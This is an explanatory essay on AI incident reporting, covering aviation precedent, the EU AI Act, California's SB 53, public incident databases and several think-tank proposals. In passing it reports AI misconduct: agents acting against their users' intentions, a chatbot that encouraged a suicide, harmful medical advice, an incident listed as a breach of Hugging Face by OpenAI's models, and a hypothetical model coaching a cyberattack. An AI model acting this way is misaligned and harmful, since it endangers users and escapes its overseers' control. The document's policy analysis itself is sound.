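# AI incident reporting: from think-tank proposals to legal duties in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

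## What incident reporting is for and whom the two laws bind

AI incident reporting means telling an outside body, usually a government agency, that an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had incident reporting schemes for decades, but the practice is new in AI. Volunteers and international bodies built the first public databases of AI incidents, mostly from press coverage and public submissions, and think tanks then argued for compulsory reporting. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain events to a public authority.

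### How a report works: an example from aviation

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and struck a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people aboard died, according to *Boeing 727-231*, an account by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The crew had misjudged how low they could safely fly, partly because the chart and the wording from air traffic control were unclear. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Those pilots reported it, as NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts. Other United pilots and the FAA heard about the danger, but the industry had no accepted way of passing such a warning to other airlines.

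The United States built one in response. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, has run it since April 1976. In Koteskey's *ASRS Reporting*, an adviser to the system's director traces one report from Los Angeles from start to finish. A pilot reported that a patch of concrete joined to a runway looked like a taxiway but led nowhere, so a crew might steer onto it by mistake. NASA passed the warning to the airport manager. The airport replied that the concrete was part of a tunnel and had to stay. Its markings already met the standards, but the airport acknowledged that the yellow "X" painted on it could be hard to see in bad weather. It said it would repaint the "X" larger and closer to the runway, which would make it clearer to other pilots.

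By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA concedes that the system's achievements are harder to quantify, because nobody can count the accidents that did not happen.

### The basic terms

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, like the United crew's approach to Dulles. The distinction is useful because a law can require reports of one and not the other. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) call both "incidents" and note that the field had no agreed definition of the term as of July 2025. They use "issue" for a flaw in a system that exists before anything has happened,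 like the misleading concrete at Los Angeles. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents, uses the related term "AI hazard" for events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, defines three kinds of reporting in its *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*. In mandatory reporting, regulations require organisations to report certain incidents. In voluntary reporting, people and organisations may report, often following guidelines, as in the NASA system. Citizen reporting is similar, but the reports come from members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups. SB 53 provides for all three. It requires some developers to report, encourages them to report incidents with smaller models that the requirement does not cover, and lets the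 public report through a portal described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

A voluntary scheme can accept almost anything, and NASA welcomes reports of events that seemed trivial at the time. A mandatory scheme needs a reporting threshold, meaning the conditions an event must meet before the law requires a report. Reportable events are called "serious incidents" in the AI Act and "critical safety incidents" in SB 53. A compute threshold, by contrast, is an amount of computation used to train a model, and it helps decide which companies have a duty at all. A company far above the compute threshold can go for years without an event it must report.

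### Three purposes that pull apart

One reason to require reports is emergency response. California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that prompt reports let the government assess and respond to dangerous capabilities as they emerge. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in full. A report meant for emergency response has to be quick and reach someone who can act on it. It can be incomplete, because responders need early information more than a polished account.

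Another purpose is learning, so that other companies can avoid a failure that one of them has already had. Reports for this purpose can be slower but need more detail. Charles Billings, formerly chief scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, held that incident reports are useful when their narratives are studied carefully, and that counting events yields little. Near misses are as instructive as accidents, often more so, because the people involved are alive to explain what they were thinking. The company's name hardly matters, but the lesson has to reach other companies, and United's did not reach TWA.

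The last aim is accountability, which Wei and Heim describe as holding actors responsible for past harms through corrective action or penalties. An investigator with this aim does need to know the company's name, as well as when its staff learned of the problem and what they did next.

Wei and Heim, who examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, argue that few reporting systems are built for both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. Their example is a voluntary scheme in which companies report directly to their regulator. If the regulator can fine companies for what they disclose, they will disclose less, leaving less to learn from.

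The aviation scheme settles that conflict in favour of learning. The regulator gives up some power to punish and gets more candid reports in return. Koteskey explains that the FAA does not use the reports in enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents. If the FAA discovers a violation another way, it may still record a finding, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has a clean recent record. Wei and Heim suggest that governments with both goals may need separate systems, such as a protected channel for industry and a citizen channel that can trigger audits.

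They leave emergencies out of their analysis, and emergency response does not clearly belong on either side. A company that fears a penalty may hesitate to report, which is a reason for protection. But anonymity, which works well for learning, does not help responders, who need to know whose model is misbehaving and whom to call.

### How the two laws came about

When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California joined them that autumn with SB 53. The final votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States and as milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed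 in 2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, opens |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 2024 | CSET and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, publish proposals for AI incident reporting |
| July 2025 | The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models begins to apply |
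| 29 September 2025 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models begin |

### Who must report in the EU

The European duty falls on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops such a model and puts it on the market. Article 55 of the Act, excerpted on the compliance page *GPAI models*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Under Article 73, incidents involving high-risk AI systems are reported to national authorities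 instead.

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk class. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The second is designation by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, because the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can therefore designate a model trained with less computation, and a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

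The threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. In its question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (December 2024), the European Commission said that "a handful" of companies were then developing systemic-risk models. It added that the number might change over time, and the Act lets the Commission amend the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

According to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the Act regulates only models that a provider places on the EU market, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point. This exclusion matters for internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model, including before release.

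### Who must report in California

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person, including a company, who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the European figure. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition does not depend on release, so a company can become a frontier developer while its model is still in training. A developer that reports an incident must also state whether it was associated with internal use.

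Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, whatever its revenue. A "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, has further duties. It must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, which in SB 53 means roughly a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. It must also send Cal OES regular summaries of its assessments of such risk from internal use of its models. The act's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing that penalty, so SB 53 is weaker at holding accountable the companies least likely to have a big compliance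 department.

Amendments to SB 53 first set the revenue threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A later analysis, the California Assembly's *SB 53*, lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, a trade press report, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as examples of the companies still covered.

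A model can exceed the EU's compute threshold but not California's. One trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and sold in both places would be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU, but its developer would have no reporting duty in California unless it had also trained, or begun to train, a model above the state's threshold. California's threshold is also slower to revise than the EU's. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

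Both laws cover companies mainly based on the scale of their models, so many makers of harmful AI fall outside them. One of CSET's examples of an AI incident is facial recognition that disproportionately misidentified women and Black, Latino and Asian shoppers as shoplifters. Software like that does one narrow task and needs far less computation to train than the large models the laws target. Its maker has no duty to report under Article 55 or SB 53, no matter how many shoppers it misidentifies, though in Europe Article 73 may apply.

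## Collecting incidents without a legal duty: the public databases

For years no law required companies to report AI incidents, so the main public databases grew out of news coverage. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) rely on people to find and submit press reports, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan the news.

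### From news story to database entry

In September 2026 New York authorities shut down 12 websites that distributed deepfake pornography, which uses AI to put real people into sexual images and videos without their consent. The sites featured about 1,200 victims, including celebrities and politicians. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has an entry on the case, dated 14 September. AI models wrote almost all of the entry.

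The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor finds incidents. It starts with Event Registry, a platform that scans over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same story into an "event". The monitor takes only events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small language model, discards those that look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. This first pass uses only a summary, so the models then repeat it on the full text of each article. Finally, another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and labels based on three articles from different outlets.

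The New York entry lists the harms as psychological harm, reputational harm and a violation of rights, the industry as media and marketing, and the AI system's task as content generation. It classifies the case as an incident rather than a hazard because the harm had already happened.

That distinction comes from definitions the OECD published in May 2024. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

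- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is defined like an incident, but with "could plausibly lead to" in place of "leads to". If the police had seized the websites' software before anyone used it, the case would have been a hazard.

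The labels follow the OECD's common reporting framework of February 2025, which has 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as its title, the country, the industry and the people affected. The framework is meant to let governments and companies in different countries describe incidents in the same way. The OECD is also building a form based on it so that people can submit incidents directly.

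### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018 as a spreadsheet. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), he explained that companies kept repeating each other's mistakes because AI, unlike aviation, had no shared record of its failures. He also borrowed the practice of giving each incident a number that anyone can cite from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which does the same for publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities.

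McGregor expected several kinds of reader. A product manager designing a recommender system for children could find Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and write requirements to prevent a repeat. A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation could find the case of a man arrested after software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

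In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at the US standards agency NIST, McGregor recalled choosing the word "incident" over "accident" and "failure" because those leave out intended harm, and over "vulnerability" and "hazard" because those do not describe events.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies, first hosted the database. The Partnership's board was split between companies and civil society groups, and its members disagreed on a lot. For instance, they could not agree to endorse a Google competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition, because some doubted that computer vision should be improved for use on people at all. McGregor therefore designed the AIID so that nobody had to settle such disagreements. The database supplies the incident numbers and source documents, and outside groups add their own classifications. The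 Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor co-founded, now runs it.

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID, and human editors review it. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) says the database includes cases in which an AI system was implicated in causing harm or nearly causing it, so near misses appear in the same list as incidents. McGregor concedes that the editors are still refining their criteria after eight years.

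### AIAAIC

AIAAIC began in June 2019 and publishes its entries in a Google spreadsheet. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes six steps that AIAAIC's editors follow: detect, assess, classify, summarise, approve and publish. When assessing a report, the editors consider its relevance, impact and credibility, and the volume of coverage. They exclude some topics, including legislation, geopolitics and artificial general intelligence.

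AIAAIC also classifies harm differently from the AIID. It separates harm outside the organisation that built or used the system, such as harm to users, from harm inside it, such as damage to its finances or reputation. Dixon and Frase found that the databases' entries are hard to compare because their categories differ.

| Database | Who decides what goes in | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors, from public submissions | 6,173 reports by May 2026; incident numbers up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 |
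| AIAAIC | An editorial team, from public submissions and its own searches | More than 1,100 entries in July 2023 |
| OECD monitor | Language models, from news articles | About 17,600 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026; about 19,000 in mid-November |

### Duplicates and disagreements

The AIID files all the reports on one event under one number. A widely covered event can produce hundreds of articles, and counting each one would mostly measure how newsworthy events were. Incident 3, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, had 18 reports in 2020. Grouping these reports also preserves their disagreement over how far technology or human error was to blame. The AIID classes a new event as a "variant" if its causes and harms closely resemble those of an existing incident.

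Matching new reports to old incidents takes editors' time. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* proposes software that would search for related incidents and suggest matches to the editors.

The OECD has already automated this step. For each new event, its software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether any of them belong together. Articles are added to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. Duplicates can appear even on the same day. Two entries dated 12 September 2026 both cover Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, calling for slower AI development.

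When articles about one event receive different labels, the OECD's software gives the event the most common one. If two of three articles are labeled as hazards, the event is labeled a hazard. No one checks the facts before the software assigns the label, and the OECD says it does not independently verify the articles.

The monitor's total is not a reliable count of harms and narrow escapes, because it includes some odd results. Its incidents include a demonstration by researchers that AI tools could match voters in Georgia to their ballots, on the grounds that showing the flaw was itself a realised harm. Its hazards include a United Nations official's appeal for regulation and, in a later view of the monitor, a German start-up's $30 million funding round for military drone software. These may be worth tracking, but they are not near misses like the United Airlines approach to Dulles.

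### Incident collection as an observational study

CSET's *AI Incident Collection*, by Frase and Dixon, proposes a more disciplined approach. They argue that the wide adoption of AI is already an experiment. Tests before release do not always predict how a system will behave in untested conditions, so people learn much about it after release. Frase and Dixon want goals and definitions settled first, and incidents then collected much as in an observational study, where researchers record what happens without controlling it.

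Such a study would cover frequent minor problems and rare, severe ones. Deadlines would vary by event. A death might require a quick report of the basic facts and, later, an analysis of the cause.

An incident reporting system would also have to choose between data that is easy to analyse and data that reveals something new. American banking offers an example. Banks must file a highly structured form for any transaction above $10,000, and criminals learned to move money in ways that did not trigger it. A later form for suspicious activity has free-text fields and categories that the Treasury updates. Its data is harder to analyse but much better for catching new kinds of crime.

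CSET's harm taxonomy was meant to supply consistent definitions. The framework behind it, *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), lays out the elements needed to identify an AI harm and lets users customise the details. Dixon and Frase describe an AI incident in general terms as having four such elements: an entity that suffered harm, the harm itself (tangible or intangible), an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

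The US National Eating Disorders Association, for example, withdrew the chatbot Tessa after it reportedly gave advice that could harm people seeking help. The AI system and its behaviour are clear, but the case meets the description only if someone was actually harmed, which a news story may not establish. The AIID has used CSET's taxonomy alongside another that classifies a system's goals, methods and failures.

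### What the counts measure

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. Both series are rising, but the OECD found more incidents in that month than the AIID did in all of 2025, so the totals depend heavily on who is counting and how.

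The AIID's editor, Daniel Atherton, warns against reading his additions as a trend. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. By the dates listed, fewer than 60 happened in those months, and more than 50 happened before 2026. Fifteen of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed AI-generated videos around the country's election, looked more closely at the local press and then worked backwards. He defends the search because it preserved incidents that international media had largely ignored, but he says such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs.

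Kosovo also shows how much a press-based database can miss. The incidents had been reported locally, but they were added to the database only when an editor searched for them. I know of no study that measures how many incidents never reach any of the three databases.

 

Press coverage also shapes which themes seem to be growing. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts its entries into 14 clusters and finds that some themes gain coverage while others lose it. A theme can lose coverage because the harm has become rarer or because editors no longer find it new. Frase and Dixon warn that reports from the public tend to peak for novel or high-interest items and then drop.

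Even a complete list of incidents would lack a denominator, a measure of how much people use the systems. If self-driving cars covered five times as many miles in a year but crashed half as often per mile, there would be two and a half times as many crashes, although each mile had become safer. McGregor used autonomous cars to make the same point in his NIST talk, and he and his colleagues are working on a method to assess separately whether harm and exposure are rising or falling. Aviation can measure changes in safety because it counts passenger miles, and McGregor's 2020 paper cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. These databases have no comparable count of chatbot conversations or generated images.

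Incidents enter a database some time after they happen, so the most recent months always look quieter than they were. McGregor and others have tried "nowcasting", a public health technique that estimates the current number of cases from incomplete reports. He said it is possible "but also super hard".

None of these methods can capture an event that never became known outside the company. The AIID lists the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as Incident 1604, but only because the breach became public. Public reports also tend to contain little about causes. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) criticises the existing repositories for lacking robust ways to bring in technical information, which is mostly held by the developer.

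McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would share their own incident data, but he admits that this has not happened as he wished. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames legal liability. A frank internal account of how a product hurt someone is useful to engineers, but the company may have to hand it over in a lawsuit. Many companies therefore collect complaints, bug reports and model flaws without calling them incidents. He advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. That might make products safer, but outsiders would learn nothing from it. Dixon and Frase concluded that mandatory reporting was needed alongside public submissions.

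## The proposals for mandatory reporting

The public databases contain only what someone outside the company noticed, so researchers began to propose that governments collect reports directly. CSET published a plan in March 2024. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US science policy think tank, followed in June, and a researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, added a national security scheme in 2025. CSET and the Apollo researcher wanted a law requiring companies to report, but the FAS plan made reporting voluntary, and CLTR's plan began with the British government's own use of AI.

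### CSET's plan for one national scheme

Dixon and Frase surveyed AI legislation for CSET and found that China, the EU, Brazil and Canada had enacted or proposed mandatory reporting, while the United States had no significant plan for it. Some US government documents recommended reporting incidents, but not necessarily to anyone outside the organisation. Dixon and Frase's proposal excludes companies' internal bug trackers and customer complaint files. They want reports to go to an independent body, such as a government agency or a professional association, because they think this makes companies more accountable.

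Dixon and Frase call their scheme "federated", meaning that a single authority sets minimum requirements and other agencies adapt them. A health regulator could add questions about patients and a transport regulator questions about roads, but every report would share a common core. They took this lesson from American healthcare, where states adopted a national list of serious medical events in different ways, which made it hard to combine the states' figures and see national trends.

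The scheme would combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Companies and others involved in building or running AI systems would have to report "covered incidents" promptly. Dixon and Frase did not define a covered incident, saying that someone would first have to decide which harms, what scale and which companies to include, so that the burden stayed proportionate. Voluntary reports would cover events outside the legal definition, and Dixon and Frase hoped that allowing them might also make companies less resistant to mandatory reporting. Citizen reports would come from people affected by AI systems. Someone whom a hiring program unfairly rejected, for example, may suspect a problem that the program's maker has never noticed. Dixon and Frase therefore wanted the groups that biased systems harm most to help design the citizen channel.

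For significant incidents, Dixon and Frase propose an independent investigation agency modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The agency would look for the root cause and recommend safety rules. Companies would have to design their AI systems so that investigators could examine them after an incident. They suggest exploring an equivalent of a flight recorder, which might save details of the system's surroundings and a "snapshot" of the model's technical data at the time of the incident. Dixon and Frase accept that companies would worry about trade secrets and security.

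Dixon and Frase base part of their case for acting early on public opinion. The German parliament voted to phase out nuclear power shortly after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and the country closed its last plants in 2023. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Dixon and Frase argue that incident reporting could ease such fears by leading to better safety measures. This seems to me the weakest part of their argument, since a growing official list of AI failures could just as easily frighten people.

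### Filling in CSET's report form

In January 2025 CSET published a template for incident reports in *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025). The paper compared twelve databases and documents on AI harm with seven reporting systems from transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. None of the twelve AI sources covered everything Dixon and Frase wanted. They preferred a simple form because people are more likely to complete it than a complex one.

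An invented example shows how the form works. A pharmacy chain in Ohio has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their prescriptions. On 3 March the chain installs an update, and the chatbot starts telling customers to take an arthritis drug once a day instead of once a week. It gives this advice to 40 people, two of whom follow it and spend four days in hospital before recovering. On 5 March a pharmacist spots the mistake, and the chain switches the chatbot off within an hour.

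| Part of the form | What the chain might write |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident (harm occurred) |
| Type of harm | Physical: two people in hospital. Economic: their medical bills |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors: after the update, the chatbot misread weekly doses as daily ones. Other factors: nobody tested the update on weekly drugs |
| Severity factors | Level: serious. Remediability: both patients recovered. Distribution: mostly people over 60. Exposed population: 40 received the advice, 2 became ill. Duration: four days in hospital. Optionality: customers could phone a pharmacist instead. Frequency: once for each patient |
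| Technical information | System card, model card and datasheet, attached |
| Context and circumstances | Purpose: answering prescription questions. Sector: healthcare. Dates: 3 to 5 March. Place: Ohio. Reporter: the chain's safety manager. Existing safeguard: a notice telling customers to check doses with a pharmacist |
| Entities and individuals | The chain, which ran the chatbot; the software company that supplied it; 40 customers, all users of the chatbot |
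| Incident response | The chain switched off the chatbot within an hour and phoned all 40 customers |
| Ethical impact | An assessment of the wider consequences, using a tool from UNESCO or the OECD's AI principles |

The first line of the form determines whether the chain has to report at all. Suppose the pharmacist had phoned all 40 customers before anyone took an extra tablet. Dixon and Frase would call that a near miss and still require a report, because it would have the same cause as the real incident and would show what prevented the harm, in this case an alert pharmacist. Suppose instead that the chain had launched the chatbot without testing it on weekly drugs, but no customer had asked about one. Dixon and Frase would call this a hazard, an unsafe condition that has not yet led to an event. They would make hazard reporting voluntary, because they fear that compulsory reports of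 every flaw and risk would swamp the agency. The OECD's definitions, by contrast, group near misses with hazards.

The form separates technical causes from others, such as weak management or deliberate misuse, to help analysts distinguish accidents from intentional harm. CSET later studied causes further, using cases from the AI Incident Database. Its *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* lists six mechanisms, some intentional, such as misuse and cyberattacks, and some unintentional, such as AI failures. The pharmacy case would be an AI failure. In the same research, CSET renewed its call for mandatory reporting, as Mitchell (2025) reported in *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*.

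The severity section is the hardest to fill in. Dixon and Frase define the size of the exposed population as a full estimate of the people adversely affected, but it is unclear whether that means the two who went to hospital or all 40 who received dangerous advice. A company that wanted to look good would report two. Dixon and Frase also don't offer a scale for ranking incidents. They say that people judge severity differently depending on the social and legal context, and that a rating system needs more work. An agency could therefore collect all seven severity factors and still have no agreed way to decide which case to investigate first.

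Investigators need the technical documents to find root causes, but these would probably have to come from another company. A model card describes an AI model's intended use and test results, a system card covers the data, code and models of the whole system, and a datasheet describes the training data. Dixon and Frase compare them to nutrition labels on food. Our pharmacy chain bought its chatbot and is unlikely to know what went into the model, so it would need these documents from its supplier, which might have got the model from another company.

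A customer's daughter could report the same event on a shorter form, giving the chatbot's name, what happened and the circumstances. Her report would not explain the cause, but it could alert the agency if the chain did not report the event. An investigator could then check whether other pharmacies used the same software and had made the same mistake without noticing. Dixon and Frase recommend an investigation agency partly to find facts like these, which a company may not know when it files its report.

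### Incidents the UK government would not hear about

In Britain, the government planned to rely on what it called a "context-based approach" to AI, in which existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, written for CLTR in 2024, argued that this left a gap. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014. Some regulators would collect some reports, but Shaffer Shane doubted that these would capture new kinds of harm from the most advanced AI. He listed four kinds of incident that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy, might not see:

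- failures of highly capable general models, including discrimination and AI agents that act against their users' intentions
- failures of AI that the government itself uses, such as a system that wrongly stops someone's benefits
- misuse, such as disinformation campaigns or attempts to develop biological weapons
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, whose users may trust them deeply and tell them a great deal

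He illustrated the last of these with the case of a Belgian man whom an AI system encouraged to end his own life in 2023. Such an app may not fall clearly under any one regulator, because its maker can sell it as entertainment while its users treat it as a therapist.

Shaffer Shane wanted incident reports to serve three purposes. The government would learn how AI was going wrong in practice and could adjust its rules. It could also coordinate the response to a major incident and then investigate the cause. Finally, the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, could check the reports for early signs of larger harms.

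His recommendations were more modest. The department should first set up a system for reporting incidents in the government's own use of AI. He called this "low-hanging fruit" and suggested building on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, an existing scheme for public bodies. The department should also ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps were, and hire people who could monitor, investigate and respond to incidents. It could run a trial database that covered the most urgent gap first and perhaps later took reports from every regulator.

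None of these steps would require a private company to report anything, and they would directly address only one of his four gaps, the government's own systems. The department would still depend on someone telling it about a dangerous companion app. In his defence, the government could start on all three steps without a new law from Parliament, and a legal power to demand reports would be of little use to an agency that cannot analyse them.

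By September 2025 CLTR was more concerned with emergencies. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, describes a later CLTR report that found the UK government lacked the powers needed to intervene in an AI crisis. Existing safeguards relied heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies. Even a prompt and accurate incident report would be of limited use to a government without the authority to act on it.

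### A voluntary hub at NIST

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) begin *Message Incoming* by asking what an AI company would do if it discovered that its model had a dangerous new capability. The company might tell the public, warn the government in confidence or quietly fix the problem before release. They propose a national AI Incident Reporting Hub to make the confidential warning easier. They wrote the memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group (*ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists AI Legislation Policy Sprint*), and the Federation of American Scientists published it.

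Companies, researchers, civil society groups and members of the public could all report to the hub. It would use the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards, so it would accept reports of dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, as well as reports of harm. Croxton and colleagues want a form with plenty of room for information but very few compulsory questions, because each compulsory question gives a company another reason not to report. They still want it to record whether the incident arose by itself or from deliberate misuse.

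Croxton and colleagues would put the hub at NIST because it works closely with companies and, like NASA in the aviation scheme, does not punish those who report. People could give their names to the hub's staff and remain anonymous to everyone else, and only government agencies could see sensitive technical details. They also want legal protection for employees who report their own company. They suggest modeling this on SB 1047, California's earlier AI bill, under which employers could not prevent or punish such disclosures.

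Companies that contributed reports could see the hub's data earlier or in more detail than the public. A company would lose this access if it refused to let the hub share its report with other contributors, but could keep it by allowing the hub to share an anonymous, edited version. This is a sensible way to reward openness, though it would matter most to companies that expected to learn from their rivals.

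After a credible warning, hub staff could investigate further and inform the leaders of agencies such as the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense. Staff might also refer incidents to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues say the hub should minimise retribution against companies that report voluntarily, but they do not explain how. Without a clear limit on enforcement like the one in the aviation scheme, a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against reporting.

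Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. For comparison, a federal programme for mandatory cyber incident reporting, which also had to write detailed regulations, received $73.9 million in 2024. Croxton's group also supported bills in Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) describes one bill that the House science committee approved in September 2024. It would have required a report on setting up an incident database, but would not have required companies to report incidents.

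Dixon and Frase of CSET found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents, probably because organisations had little incentive to report them unless required to. Croxton and colleagues reply that companies already disclose cybersecurity flaws voluntarily, because doing so builds public trust and earns goodwill from enforcement agencies. Those benefits may persuade a company to disclose a flaw it has already fixed, but they seem less likely to persuade it to disclose a discovery that could delay a product.

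### A 24-hour duty for national security threats

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a much narrower scheme with much stronger powers. Ortega compares advanced AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, fields in which the worst accidents or attacks could quickly kill thousands of people. He thought publicly available AI systems did not yet pose such a threat but might within a few years. His regime would have three phases.

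In the first phase, a company would write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced AI system to the public, which is a structured argument that the system does not pose national security risks. The case might make a broad claim, for example that the system poses no unacceptable cyber threat. The company would support this with narrower claims, such as that the system cannot help a technically skilled person without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit security flaws. It would then back the narrower claims with evidence. For example, it might run an experiment showing that cybersecurity novices who looked for flaws with the AI's help did no better than those who worked alone.

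Ortega then defines an incident as "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". Suppose a company has claimed that its system could not meaningfully help a non-expert carry out a man-in-the-middle attack (secretly intercepting messages between two machines) on critical infrastructure. After release, the company discovers that the system is coaching a non-expert through such an attack on an electricity substation. The claim was false, so the company has to report the incident, whether or not anyone loses power.

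Ortega prefers this to the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. If staff at an AI company learn that someone will use its system to help flood a water treatment plant's network with traffic, and nobody on duty understands water plants, they may not know whether serious harm is plausible. Under his scheme, they would look at what the company had already claimed about cyberattacks. The company would have done most of the difficult thinking before release, when it had time and could consult experts.

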